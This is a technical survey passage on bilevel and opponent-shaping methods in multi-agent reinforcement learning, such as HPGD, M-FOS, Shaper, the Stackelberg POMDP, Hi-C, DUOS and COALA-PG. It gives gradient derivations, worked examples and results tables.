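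Entropy also removes the need for the learner's second derivative. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, study a leader that sets the rewards or rules of a decision problem, which the learner then solves. With entropy, the learner has a unique optimal policy, in which the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(Q^*/\beta)$. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the learner's expected return, including entropy, after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The response therefore has an explicit derivative:

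$$\frac{d\pi^*(a\mid s)}{d\theta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi^*(a\mid s)\,\partial_\theta A(s,a),$$

where the *advantage* $A$ is $Q^*$ minus its average over the learner's actions in that situation. The leader can calculate $\partial_\theta A$ with the learner's policy held fixed, because small changes to an optimal policy have no first-order effect on its value. It watches the learner play and adds up the derivatives of the learner's rewards, plus a term for any change in the transition probabilities. If the leader is itself a player in the game, its moves are part of the learner's transitions, and their contribution to that term is the leader's own score.

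The HPGD algorithm can be used without knowing how the learner trains. It requires samples of the learner's behaviour, the derivatives of the rewards and rules, and a learner whose policy is within a root-mean-square distance $\delta$ of the optimum. After $T$ leader updates, the expected squared gradient is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, provided that $\delta$ also shrinks at that rate.

Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues tested HPGD on a grid of four rooms, where a learner walks to one of two goals. The leader is rewarded when the learner passes through a marked cell. It can impose penalties elsewhere, but doing so reduces its own reward. In one setting HPGD scored 0.91, compared with 0.58 for a method with exact gradients and 0.59 for one that used no derivatives. The other two methods steered the learner through the marked cell only when its goal made this possible with little loss to the leader's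 reward. HPGD's noisy updates seem to have helped it escape this local optimum. However, across nine combinations of entropy weight and how much penalties reduce the leader's reward, HPGD was clearly ahead in two and the exact-gradient method in four.

The explicit formula assumes that the learner can represent the optimal random policy, which a neural network may not be able to do. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) allows for this and bounds the resulting error in the leader's gradient. The bound depends on how far the network's best policy is from the optimal one, and on how much the derivatives of their log-probabilities differ. A more flexible network can reduce this error, but more data doesn't.

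### A second response instead of second derivatives

A leader can also measure its influence by comparing two nearby responses. Let $\phi_0$ be the learner's ordinary response, and let $\phi_c$ be its response if it maximised $J^2 + cJ^1$ for a small $c$, as though it cared slightly about the leader. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J^1(\theta,\phi_c) + \frac{\nabla_\theta J^2(\theta,\phi_c) - \nabla_\theta J^2(\theta,\phi_0)}{c}$$

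approaches the leader's full gradient as $c$ shrinks. In the quadratic example, $\phi_0$ is $x$ and $\phi_c$ is $x + c$. The derivative of the learner's return with respect to $x$ is $y - x$, which is 0 at the first response and $c$ at the second. Dividing the difference by $c$ gives 1, the correct response term.

This method uses only first derivatives, but dividing by $c$ amplifies noise. If each estimate of $\nabla_\theta J^2$ has an independent error of 0.1 and $c$ is 0.01, the error in the quotient is about 14. Saxena and colleagues explain how this increases the number of samples needed by an earlier method of this kind, from *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With $B$ samples per update, the squared error is about $c^2$ from the approximation plus $1/(c^2B)$ from noise. The best choice of $c$ makes both terms about $1/\sqrt{B}$. To bring the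 squared gradient down to $\varepsilon$, the leader therefore needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples in each of $1/\varepsilon$ updates, or $1/\varepsilon^3$ in total.

In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) reduce the total to about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples by evaluating both responses on the same weighted trajectories, so that most of the noise cancels in the difference between them. Saxena and colleagues reach the same rate with their explicit formula. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the total falls from a million samples to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

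Guarantees of this kind often assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the gap between the current return and the best one. Under this condition, a learner can't get stuck at a poor stationary point. Gaur and colleagues construct a smooth policy class that violates the condition, even though every action has positive probability and the critic can represent every value exactly. They instead penalize the learner strongly for moving away from a reference policy, which gives its objective the needed curvature near that policy. Their result therefore concerns the best response near the reference policy, and the global best response may lie elsewhere.

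Both 2026 papers use reward learning from human preferences as an example, where one designer controls both the reward model and the policy that responds to it. A leader facing an independent opponent can't make the opponent give weight to the leader's return. The leader would have to find $\phi_c$ in a simulation, which requires an accurate model of the opponent's payoffs.

### Several learners in equilibrium

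If several learners adapt to the leader and to each other, a finished response is a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner gains by changing its policy alone. Let $F(\theta,\phi)$ be the list of every learner's gradient with respect to its own parameters. At an interior equilibrium $F = 0$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -(\nabla_\phi F)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta F.$$

The matrix $\nabla_\phi F$ includes how each learner's gradient depends on the others. Suppose learner 1 earns $-(y_1 - x - by_2)^2/2$ and learner 2 earns the same with the roles swapped, so each does best by choosing $x$ plus $b$ times the other's choice. Their equilibrium is $y_1 = y_2 = x/(1-b)$. With $b = 0.5$, both choices rise by 2 when the leader raises $x$ by 1, although each would rise by only 1 if the other stayed fixed.

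With $b = 1.5$, the equilibrium is $y_1 = y_2 = -2x$. The matrix is invertible, and the formula gives the correct derivative of the equilibrium, −2. But gradient learners that start slightly above the equilibrium push each other up without limit, so a leader also has to check that the equilibrium is stable under the learners' actual updates.

*Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* extends the formula to learners with constraints, such as the requirement that probabilities can't be negative. It differentiates the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which generalise the first-order condition to constrained problems. The derivative is well defined if the equilibrium is unique and the resulting matrix is invertible.

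Many games have several equilibria, and which one the learners reach may be random. The paper shows that planning for the best or the worst of them can be a serious mistake. Suppose each of three commitments leads to one of three equilibria with equal probability, and the leader's payoffs are:

| Commitment | Possible payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 0, −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 99, 99, −1 | 65.7 |

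An optimist picks the first and a pessimist the second, and both average 0.

The paper differentiates the average by treating the probability of each equilibrium as a fluid that moves when $\theta$ changes. If $v$ is the velocity of this *equilibrium flow*, the leader's gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta J^1 + v^\top\nabla_\phi J^1$ over sampled equilibria. For an isolated equilibrium whose probability doesn't change locally, $v$ equals the implicit derivative. The leader can then sample one equilibrium, differentiate it, and get an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

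The condition on probabilities is strong. Suppose there are two equilibria, worth 0 and 10 to the leader, and a change in its policy raises the chance of the better one from 50% to 60% without moving either equilibrium. The leader gains 1 on average, but the implicit gradient is zero. The formula also fails when equilibria form a continuous set, because the matrix is then singular. The paper uses an approximate solution in that case, on the hypothesis that it is close enough.

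In its experiments, a leader paid subsidies to players in matrix games, reimbursed defenders who guard overlapping targets, or sold insurance against cyberattacks. The leader earned more with the implicit gradient than with general-purpose optimisers or a standard reformulation of the problem. A solver computed the equilibria to a small tolerance, so these results show how well the gradient works when the followers reach equilibrium.

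### Learners that cycle or settle only on average

Some learners circle an equilibrium instead of reaching it. Suppose two learners have payoffs $(y_1-x)(y_2-x)$ and $-(y_1-x)(y_2-x)$. The only equilibrium is $y_1 = y_2 = x$, and the implicit formula gives a response of 1 for each. But simultaneous gradient steps make the learners spiral away from this point. With a step size of 0.1, both their distance from it and the error in an unrolled derivative grow about 145-fold over 1,000 updates.

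With very small steps, the learners trace a near-circle whose average is the equilibrium. Depending on the leader's payoff function, its average payoff may still differ from its equilibrium payoff. A leader that earns $y_1$ gets the equilibrium value on average. A leader that earns $-(y_1-x)^2$ would get 0 at equilibrium, but loses $r^2/2$ on average if the circle has radius $r$.

For games with finitely many actions, the relevant average is over the learners' joint actions. No-regret learners may never settle, but *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) points out that their joint history of play converges to the set of *correlated* or *coarse correlated* equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by deviating after hearing the recommendation. The coarse version only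 rules out gains from deviating before hearing it.

Correlated equilibria are also easier to differentiate through than Nash equilibria. A game's Nash equilibria may form disconnected pieces that appear or vanish as the payoffs change, whereas its correlated equilibria form a single convex set. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris allow each player a gain of up to 0.01 from deviating and select the equilibrium with the highest entropy. This equilibrium is unique and has a derivative with respect to the payoffs for almost all payoffs. However, no-regret learners approach the set and not necessarily this point in it, so the derivative may not describe how the payoffs affect where a particular group of learners ends up.

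Solving for the equilibrium exactly at every step would be slow, so they use a neural network, trained in advance, that predicts it from the payoffs. A second network designs contracts or taxes and learns by differentiating through the first. In the contract task, an employer who sees only the outcome pays two workers. In the scheduling task, taxes encourage players to spread their jobs across machines so that the last machine finishes sooner. The average improvement over no intervention was:

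| Task and equilibrium | With the network's predicted equilibrium | With the exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Contracts, coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling, correlated | 0.339 | 0.096 |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated | 0.211 | 0.050 |

Between 39% and 80% of the improvement disappears when an exact solver computes the equilibrium. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris suggest that the designer may be exploiting errors in the predicted equilibrium. They propose continuing to train the predictor on the games the designer produces.

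## Treating the learner as part of the environment

Look-ahead and implicit gradients calculate the learner's reaction from a model of its payoffs, update rule or equilibrium. A leader doesn't need these calculations if it can repeatedly let learners adapt to it and record its own returns. It can then treat the learner as part of the environment, like the physics in a simulated driving task, and has to deal with the learner's reactions without having to differentiate them.

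### The learner's parameters as a hidden state

The leader chooses a policy $\theta_m$ for each episode $m$ of a trial. After the episode, the learner's parameters move from $\phi_m$ to $\phi_{m+1}$ with probability $P(\phi_{m+1} \mid \phi_m, \theta_m)$, which accounts for both the learner's update rule and the randomness in the games it learned from. This gives a POMDP in which each step is a whole episode and the learner's update is part of the transition rule. The state contains both players' policies, the leader's action is its next policy, and its reward is its return from the episode. Lu and colleagues call this problem the *meta-game*.

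Let $\mu_\psi(\theta_m \mid o_m)$ be the probability that a leader with trainable parameters $\psi$ picks $\theta_m$ after observing $o_m$. The probability of a complete trial is

$$c \prod_{m} \mu_\psi(\theta_m \mid o_m)\,P(\phi_{m+1} \mid \phi_m, \theta_m),$$

where $c$ covers the starting policies and the observations. Neither $c$ nor $P$ contains $\psi$, so both drop out of the score, as the environment's terms do in an ordinary policy gradient:

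$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_\psi \log \mu_\psi(\theta_m \mid o_m) \sum_{j=m}^{M} J^1(\theta_j, \phi_j)\Big].$$

The formula still includes the leader's influence on the learner, because the score of $\theta_m$ multiplies the returns of all later episodes, and those returns depend on what the learner learned from $\theta_m$. The formula doesn't differentiate the learner's update, so the update doesn't have to be differentiable. For example, the learner could try a list of policies and keep the best.

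The leader can therefore plan over much longer periods. According to Lu and colleagues, Meta-MAPG could handle only 7 learner updates in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while they trained their own leaders on trials with 100. However, every sample requires a complete learning run.

The reduction also assumes that the leader meets the same mix of learners in every trial. If the learners' algorithm improves between trials, the transition rule changes and the leader is again learning in a nonstationary environment.

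### What the leader observes and remembers

In M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, a *meta-policy* chooses the policy that the leader will use in the next episode. For small matrix games, it observes the five probabilities that define each player's last policy and outputs five new ones for the leader. The learners in these experiments update using only those ten observed probabilities, so no state is hidden from the meta-policy. Observing and outputting every parameter is impractical for neural-network policies with thousands of parameters, so for these the meta-policy takes the play from past episodes as input and outputs a short vector. This vector is an extra input to a second network, which plays the game. Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with PPO or a genetic algorithm.

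Two M-FOS agents can also train against each other without the endless sequence of higher-order LOLA agents, because neither differentiates through the other. But each then learns independently in the meta-game, where the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

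The Good Shepherd, by Balaguer and colleagues, is much simpler. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a single network without memory that changes only after a trial ends. Its input is the current state of the game, usually the last round in a repeated matrix game. The Good Shepherd is a true commitment, so the learner can find a best reply to it.

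That is a serious handicap in matching pennies, where a learner can get at least 0 on average against any fixed policy by playing at random. Khan and colleagues found that the Good Shepherd earned 0.0 per round, while their own leader, Shaper, earned 0.9 out of a possible 1. A no-regret learner would not have lost that much over a long trial, but their naive learner used PPO, which does not guarantee no regret.

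Shaper is a single recurrent network that keeps its hidden state across the episodes of a trial and resets it when the trial ends. Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information in that state. *History* is what has happened in the current episode, which a leader needs in order to punish a defection. *Context* is what has happened across the trial's episodes, which shows how the learner is changing. M-FOS uses separate networks for the two.

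Khan and colleagues tested the value of context by resetting the hidden state between episodes. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, this reduced the average reward from 0.5 to 0. With 100-round episodes, the reward stayed at 0.5 because a leader can infer the learner's current policy within one long episode. In a prisoner's dilemma test, the learner stopped updating after two episodes, and Shaper responded by exploiting the frozen policy. It received −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 without context, where mutual cooperation yields −1.

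The learner updates from an inner batch of many parallel games, but each copy of Shaper's hidden state follows only one of them. Khan and colleagues therefore mixed each hidden state with the average over the batch at every step. This helped M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference in their other tests, including those with Shaper.

Memory doesn't help in every environment. In the Coin Game, the Good Shepherd earned 5.4 per episode and Shaper 4.6. Khan and colleagues explain that the current positions often reveal past moves. For example, when two players are on the same square as a coin, one of them has almost always just taken the other's coin. In a larger grid game based on the prisoner's dilemma, where players see only part of the map, Shaper earned 22.4, compared with 16.2 for the Good Shepherd and 15.5 for M-FOS. Khan and colleagues suspect that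 M-FOS could represent equally good policies, but that its more complicated design makes them harder to find.

### The Stackelberg POMDP

Memory across episodes is useful to a leader that collects reward throughout the trial. If reward counts only after the learner has finished adapting, the same memory lets the leader show the learner one policy and then play another, as the leaders with a phase flag did in the five-round prisoner's dilemma. The Stackelberg POMDP of Gerstgrasser and colleagues is a version of the reduction that prevents this.

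It requires the learner to be a *policy-interactive response algorithm*, which can access the leader's policy only through queries. Each query specifies a history of observations that the leader might have in the game, and the answer is one action drawn from the leader's policy for that history. The algorithm updates its internal state after every answer and returns a learner policy after at most $E$ queries. Ordinary learning from play qualifies because every situation that arises in play is a query. A learner that tries $K$ candidate policies in a game of $T$ steps needs at most $KT$ queries.

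An episode of the POMDP has the two phases described earlier. The query phase consists of $E$ unrewarded answers. Then, in the reward phase, the leader plays a new game of $T$ steps against the policy that the algorithm returned.

The leader's policy must be *memoryless*, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current observation of the POMDP. That observation is the leader's entire history in the current game, so the leader can still play tit-for-tat or any other strategy that depends on earlier rounds. Its actions can't depend on earlier queries, or on whether it is answering a query or playing for reward. This restriction ensures that the learner responds to the policy it will actually face, whereas in most POMDPs forgetting past observations lowers the best achievable return.

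Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that every leader policy in the original game corresponds to a memoryless policy in the POMDP with the same expected return, and vice versa. An optimal memoryless policy is therefore an optimal commitment against that response algorithm. The proof gives corresponding policies the same action probabilities for the same game history. The response algorithm then starts the same way in both problems, receives answers with the same probabilities and updates by the same rule, so by induction over the $E$ queries it returns each learner policy with the same probability. The reward phase is a fresh game against that learner policy, and the query phase adds no reward, so the expected return equals $J_{\text{fin}}$.

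The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the optimum. A policy gradient that gives the query actions no credit can change the policy in the wrong direction, as the one-action game showed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used PPO with a critic that also received information hidden from the leader, such as the state of the learner's algorithm. Such a critic can distinguish an early stage of learning from a late one even when the leader's observation is the same in both.

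The query phase can be very long, but a deterministic leader always gives the same answer to the same question, so the software can store and reuse its answers. In the marketplace experiment below, the sellers learn for at least 100,000 rounds but can post only 120 different pairs of prices, so the leader makes at most 120 decisions per episode. However, a deterministic leader can't make random commitments, which were worth 2.5 instead of 2 in Conitzer's table.

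When the learner is a large neural network, retraining it for every new commitment may be too slow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues train a stand-in once, against many different leader policies. The stand-in receives the leader's answers to a few fixed queries as extra input and learns to respond well to the policy they indicate. They then freeze the stand-in and train the leader against it, so the query phase consists of only those few queries. Theorem 5.1 still applies, but the commitment is optimal against the stand-in. A few answers can't fully identify an arbitrary policy, and the method so far handles only one learner at a time.

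### An auction, a marketplace and an arcade game

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' first application is a seller that wants to give one item to whichever of two buyers values it more. A standard mechanism offers each buyer in turn a take-it-or-leave-it price. Suppose the first buyer's value is 0.2 with probability 0.8 and 1 otherwise, and the second's is 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. The best such mechanism offers the item to the second buyer at 0.2 and, if that buyer refuses, gives it to the first. The average value to the recipient is 0.38. If the seller knew both values, it could always choose the buyer who values the item more, and the average would be 0.44.

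The learned mechanisms let each buyer first send one of two messages, which affect the order and the prices. Buyers may lie, so the response algorithm has them learn what to send by multiplicative weights. It stops when no buyer can gain more than 0.05 on average by switching to a fixed message. In this example, all 25 trained leaders reached 0.44. With more possible values per buyer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results were:

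| Possible values per buyer | Best without messages | Learned, with messages | Perfect allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the example) | 0.380 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.706 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 0.650 | 0.690 | 0.700 |
| 6 | 0.650 | 0.684 | 0.694 |

The learned figures average the best checkpoint from each run, so they somewhat overstate performance. At the end of training, 84% of runs with four possible values had a perfect allocation, but no runs with five or six did.

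In the second application, an online marketplace decides which of two sellers' products to display. The sellers set prices by Q-learning, which can settle on high prices without any agreement between them. Their production cost is either 1.0 or 1.5, and the marketplace sees only the prices. It tries to maximise consumer surplus, which rises with lower prices and with more choice.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the learned rules with two simple ones, choosing the best settings for each in separate tests. The fixed cap displays every seller that charges 1.55 or less. The clipped threshold displays only the cheaper seller, or both if they tie, except that it always displays sellers that charge up to about 1.31 and never displays those that charge more than 1.55. The researchers also tested 10,000 random rules and kept the best.

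| Display rule | Surplus at cost 1.0 | Surplus at cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Clipped threshold | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned, median of 25 runs | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |

On average, the learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4% but fell short of the clipped threshold. Five of the 25 runs did worse than the fixed cap. Six reached 0.755, better than the clipped threshold, so a platform that could train several leaders, test them and use the best one would do better than the mean. But training each leader took 20,000 complete runs of seller learning, while the clipped threshold was chosen from only 120 candidates.

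The best learned rules also show why the learning process matters. One of them differs from the clipped threshold only when the sellers' prices are unequal. This difference changes the profits that sellers see while they explore. Both rules lead to equal prices in the end, but at the lower cost, the learned rule brought both sellers to a price of 1.31 in all 25 tests, while the clipped threshold did so in 20. Gerstgrasser and colleagues haven't tested whether the advantage holds with a different seller algorithm.

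The third application tests trained stand-ins in a modified version of the arcade game *Space Invaders*. Two agents, a seller and a buyer, play separate copies of the game. The seller receives five bullets over 200 moves and can fire each one or sell it to the buyer, which values points ten times as highly. The leader commits to five numbers, which are its prices if it is the seller or the most it will pay for each bullet if it is the buyer. The stand-in sees these numbers before play begins.

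Leaders in both roles started at 0.5. After training, the average price was 0.66 when the seller led and 0.24 when the buyer led. The seller earned 3.28 as leader and 1.17 as follower, while the buyer earned 2.43 as leader and 1.02 as follower. These averages cover 25 leaders in each role, but all 25 faced the same stand-in. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that a leader may exploit errors in its simulated followers and then fail with real ones. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris suspected their incentive designers of the same problem.

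### Changing the commitment and waiting

A leader that can't simulate or restart the learner can still experiment on it directly. In *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2024) propose a method, Hi-C, that needs neither the learner's payoffs nor its update rule. At step $n$, the leader has a list of parameters $x_n$. It draws a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, for each parameter. If $\Delta_n$ is the list of signs and $\delta_n$ a small number, the leader plays $\tilde x_n = x_n + \delta_n \Delta_n$ for $k_n$ rounds while the learner adapts. It then measures its payoff $v_n$ against the learner's latest strategy and changes every parameter $i$, with step size $\alpha_n$:

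$$\text{change in parameter } i = \alpha_n\,v_n \times \frac{\Delta_n^i}{\delta_n}.$$

To see why this follows the gradient, suppose the learner has finished adapting. Then $v_n = F(\tilde x_n)$, where $F(x) = f(x, r(x))$ is the leader's payoff from $x$ once the learner has settled on its reply $r(x)$. For small $\delta_n$,

$$\frac{\Delta_n^i}{\delta_n}\,F(x_n + \delta_n\Delta_n) \approx \frac{\Delta_n^i}{\delta_n}\,F(x_n) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x^i} + \sum_{j \neq i}\Delta_n^i\Delta_n^j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x^j}.$$

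The signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the first and last terms average to zero, leaving the full derivative of $F$, including the response term.

In the quadratic game from the previous section, the leader earns $y - x^2/2$ and the learner settles at $y = x$. At $x = 0.5$ with $\delta = 0.1$, the leader tries either 0.6, which earns 0.42, or 0.4, which earns 0.32. Its two possible gradient estimates are $+4.2$ and $-3.2$. Their average is 0.5, the correct derivative, but each estimate is far from it.

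The waiting time $k_n$ determines how much of the learner's response the leader measures. If the learner's step size is 0.1 and the leader waits ten rounds, the learner covers 65.1% of the distance to its new best reply. The average estimate is then $0.651 - x$, and the leader stops at 0.651, the same point it would reach with ten look-ahead steps. Waiting too few rounds therefore causes the same error as looking ahead too few steps, even though the leader has no model of the learner.

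Loftin and colleagues prove that Hi-C converges to a *differential Stackelberg equilibrium* under the same conditions as earlier methods that used the learner's payoffs, provided the learner approaches its best response fast enough within each commitment. At such an equilibrium, the leader's policy is locally optimal given the learner's response, and the learner's policy is locally optimal given the leader's policy. They derive a schedule of waiting times for learners whose payoff is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They also propose a way for two agents that both use Hi-C to negotiate which one will lead.

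### Learning the leader's update rule

The leader can also learn the rule it uses to update its policy. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network that changes the leader's policy after every episode. Their method, DUOS, starts each trial with a random policy, so whatever the leader achieves comes from the update rule. When the leader meets a new opponent, the rule needs only the leader's own payoffs and a record of the moves and rewards in the games it has played.

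In matrix games, a one-round memory can distinguish five situations. For each one, the rule takes as input how often the situation arose, what the opponent tended to do, and the leader's current policy and average reward. The rule also has a memory of earlier episodes. It outputs a change $y_k$ to the log-odds of the leader's action in each situation, and a second network, which holds the policy, adjusts to match.

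Training trials last 100 episodes. Differentiating through that many updates by both players could make the gradient explode, so Lee and colleagues use a score-function estimator. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$ to the rule's output and apply the noisy change $\tilde y_k$. If $\psi$ now stands for the rule's parameters, the contribution of update $k$ to the gradient is

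$$\hat g_k = (G_k - b_k)\,\nabla_\psi \log \mathcal{N}(\tilde y_k;\, y_k, \sigma^2 I) = (G_k - b_k)\,\frac{(\nabla_\psi y_k)^\top(\tilde y_k - y_k)}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $G_k$ is a weighted sum of the leader's returns after the update. The first episodes count about 16 times as much as the last ones, which rewards rules that work quickly. If the noise made a change larger and $G_k$ exceeds the baseline $b_k$, the rule moves towards making that change larger.

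For the baseline, Lee and colleagues run four trials with the same opponent and starting policies but separate random draws. Each trial's $b_k$ is the average of $G_k$ over the other three trials. Subtracting this average doesn't bias the gradient, because the other trials' draws are independent of the trial's own. It also removes the part of the return that comes from a favorable or unfavorable start, because all four trials share the same starting point.

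The training opponents are copies of DUOS, naive learners, and players that almost always choose the same action. Lee and colleagues then add opponents trained specifically to exploit the current rule. In matching pennies, adding them reduced a newly trained exploiter's gain from 0.38 to 0.14 per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance.

They compared DUOS with other methods in five games, using trials of 50 episodes in the matrix games and 16 in the Coin Game. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. In Stag Hunt, hunting a stag together pays the most, but hunting it alone pays nothing. DUOS played both with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. The table covers the four methods that entered every game, on a scale where the best entrant in a game gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

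| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Shaper | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS has the highest mean, although it won only the prisoner's dilemma. Even there, it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. It still came first because the score counts a player's own reward, and because it earned 3.96 per round against the naive learner, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Without the naive learner, its lead over the runner-up, a version of LOLA, would shrink by roughly half, but DUOS would remain first.

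By the end of a trial, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the trials with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds by the end. The high reward therefore depends on DUOS changing its policy during the trial, so looking for a good commitment in the final policy would not explain it.

DUOS also cooperated with copies of itself in 93% of rounds. This is less surprising given that, in training against copies, each player's reward was the average of both players' returns, which gave each a direct reason to help the other.

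The ranking depends on which methods the comparison included. Lee and colleagues left out two competing methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, because they couldn't reproduce the published results. Their version of Shaper also fell slightly short of its target in the prisoner's dilemma.

In Chicken, scoring well conflicts with resisting exploitation. Shaper and M-FOS rarely swerve, and DUOS rarely swerves against them, so most of these rounds end in a crash. In a tournament without Shaper, a rule trained on Chicken scored 2.11, compared with 1.81 for the prisoner's-dilemma rule. But it scored higher by giving way, and a trained exploiter could gain 0.89 per round from it, compared with 0.02 from the other rule.

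The Coin Game has too many situations to adjust one by one, so the rule can only multiply parts of an ordinary REINFORCE step by numbers between −1 and 1. After training, all the multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS had learned to be a naive learner.

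## Credit for actions whose effects arrive in later episodes

A leader that treats the learner as part of its environment doesn't need the learner's update rule, but it still has to work out which of its own actions changed the learner. Suppose the leader rewards a cooperative move with cooperation in episode 3 of an iterated prisoner's dilemma. It immediately gives up one point in one of the 16 games it is playing in parallel. Once the learner updates and becomes more inclined to cooperate, the leader benefits in all 16 games of every later episode.

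The benefit is also spread across the batch, because each of the $B$ games in the inner batch contributes only $1/B$ of the learner's update. If an action would raise the leader's later return by $g$ when the learner learned from that game alone, then with a batch it raises the later return by roughly $g/B$ in each of the $B$ games, for a total gain of about $g$. A leader that tracks only the game in which it acted counts all of the reward the action gives up but only $g/B$ of the gain. With a large batch, it will learn to avoid actions whose total gain is well above the reward they give up.

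### The COALA-PG gradient

Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient that accounts for this, which they call COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). Number the steps of a trial from 1 to $MT$, where $M$ is the number of episodes and $T$ the number of rounds in each. In game $b$ at step $l$, the leader takes action $a_l^b$ after the history $h_l^b$, which goes back to the start of the trial, and receives the reward $r_l^b$. The leader maximises its summed return averaged over the batch:

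$$\bar J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{l=1}^{MT} r_l^b\Big].$$

The leader chooses its actions in each game from that game's history alone, using the same parameters $\theta$ in all of them. The probability of a complete trial is therefore the product of $\pi_\theta(a_l^b \mid h_l^b)$ over all games and steps, times factors for the game's rules and the learner's moves and updates. Those other factors don't contain $\theta$, so the usual score-function argument gives

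$$\nabla \bar J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b}\sum_{l} \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_l^b \mid h_l^b)\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'}\sum_{l'} r_{l'}^{b'}\Big].$$

This formula multiplies every score by the rewards of the whole trial in all $B$ games. Many of those products average to zero. An action can't affect rewards that came before it. It also can't affect the other games in the current episode, because the games influence each other only through the learner's update, which happens after the episode ends. If $m_l$ is the episode that contains step $l$, removing these terms leaves

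$$\nabla \bar J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b}\sum_{l} \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_l^b \mid h_l^b)\Big(\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{l'=l}^{m_l T} r_{l'}^{b}}_{\text{rest of this game}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'}\sum_{l'=m_l T+1}^{MT} r_{l'}^{b'}}_{\text{later episodes, all games}}\Big)\Big].$$

This is Theorem 3.1 of the paper. The obvious alternative, which Meulemans and colleagues call the *batch-unaware* gradient, is to treat each game as a separate trial, apply an ordinary policy gradient to it, and average the results. This credits an action only with later rewards from its own game, while COALA-PG credits it with the average later reward across all $B$ games, including the improvement it helped bring about in the other 15.

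COALA-PG also multiplies the rewards from the rest of the current game by $1/B$, because that game is only one of the $B$ games averaged in the objective.

The last difference is that COALA-PG sums the score terms over games instead of averaging them. Each action's effect on the objective is of order $1/B$, so summing $B$ of these effects keeps the gradient from vanishing as the batch grows. If $B$ is fixed, averaging would only shrink the gradient, whereas the other two differences can reverse its direction. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps, would largely undo the shrinkage.

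The theorem also gives a way to estimate a gradient much like LOLA's without second derivatives. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the leader's policy reads only the current episode and each simulated learner starts from the other player's current parameters $\phi$, COALA-PG follows the gradient of the leader's expected return summed over the learner's whole path from $\phi$. LOLA-DiCE counts only the return at the end of that path and ignores the noise in the learner's updates, which COALA-PG averages over.

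### An example with 16 games

Let $B = 16$. Suppose an action lowers the leader's return by 1 now and raises it by $3/16$ in each of the 16 later games. The later gains total 3, so the action is worth $+2$ over the whole batch, or $+0.125$ per game.

COALA-PG gives the action's score the weight

$$\frac{1}{16}(-1) + \frac{1}{16}\Big(16 \times \frac{3}{16}\Big) = -0.0625 + 0.1875 = +0.125,$$

which is the correct value. M-FOS, the method of Lu and colleagues, averages later returns over the batch in the same way but leaves the current return at full size. Its weight is $-1 + 3/16 = -0.8125$, so it makes a profitable action less likely.

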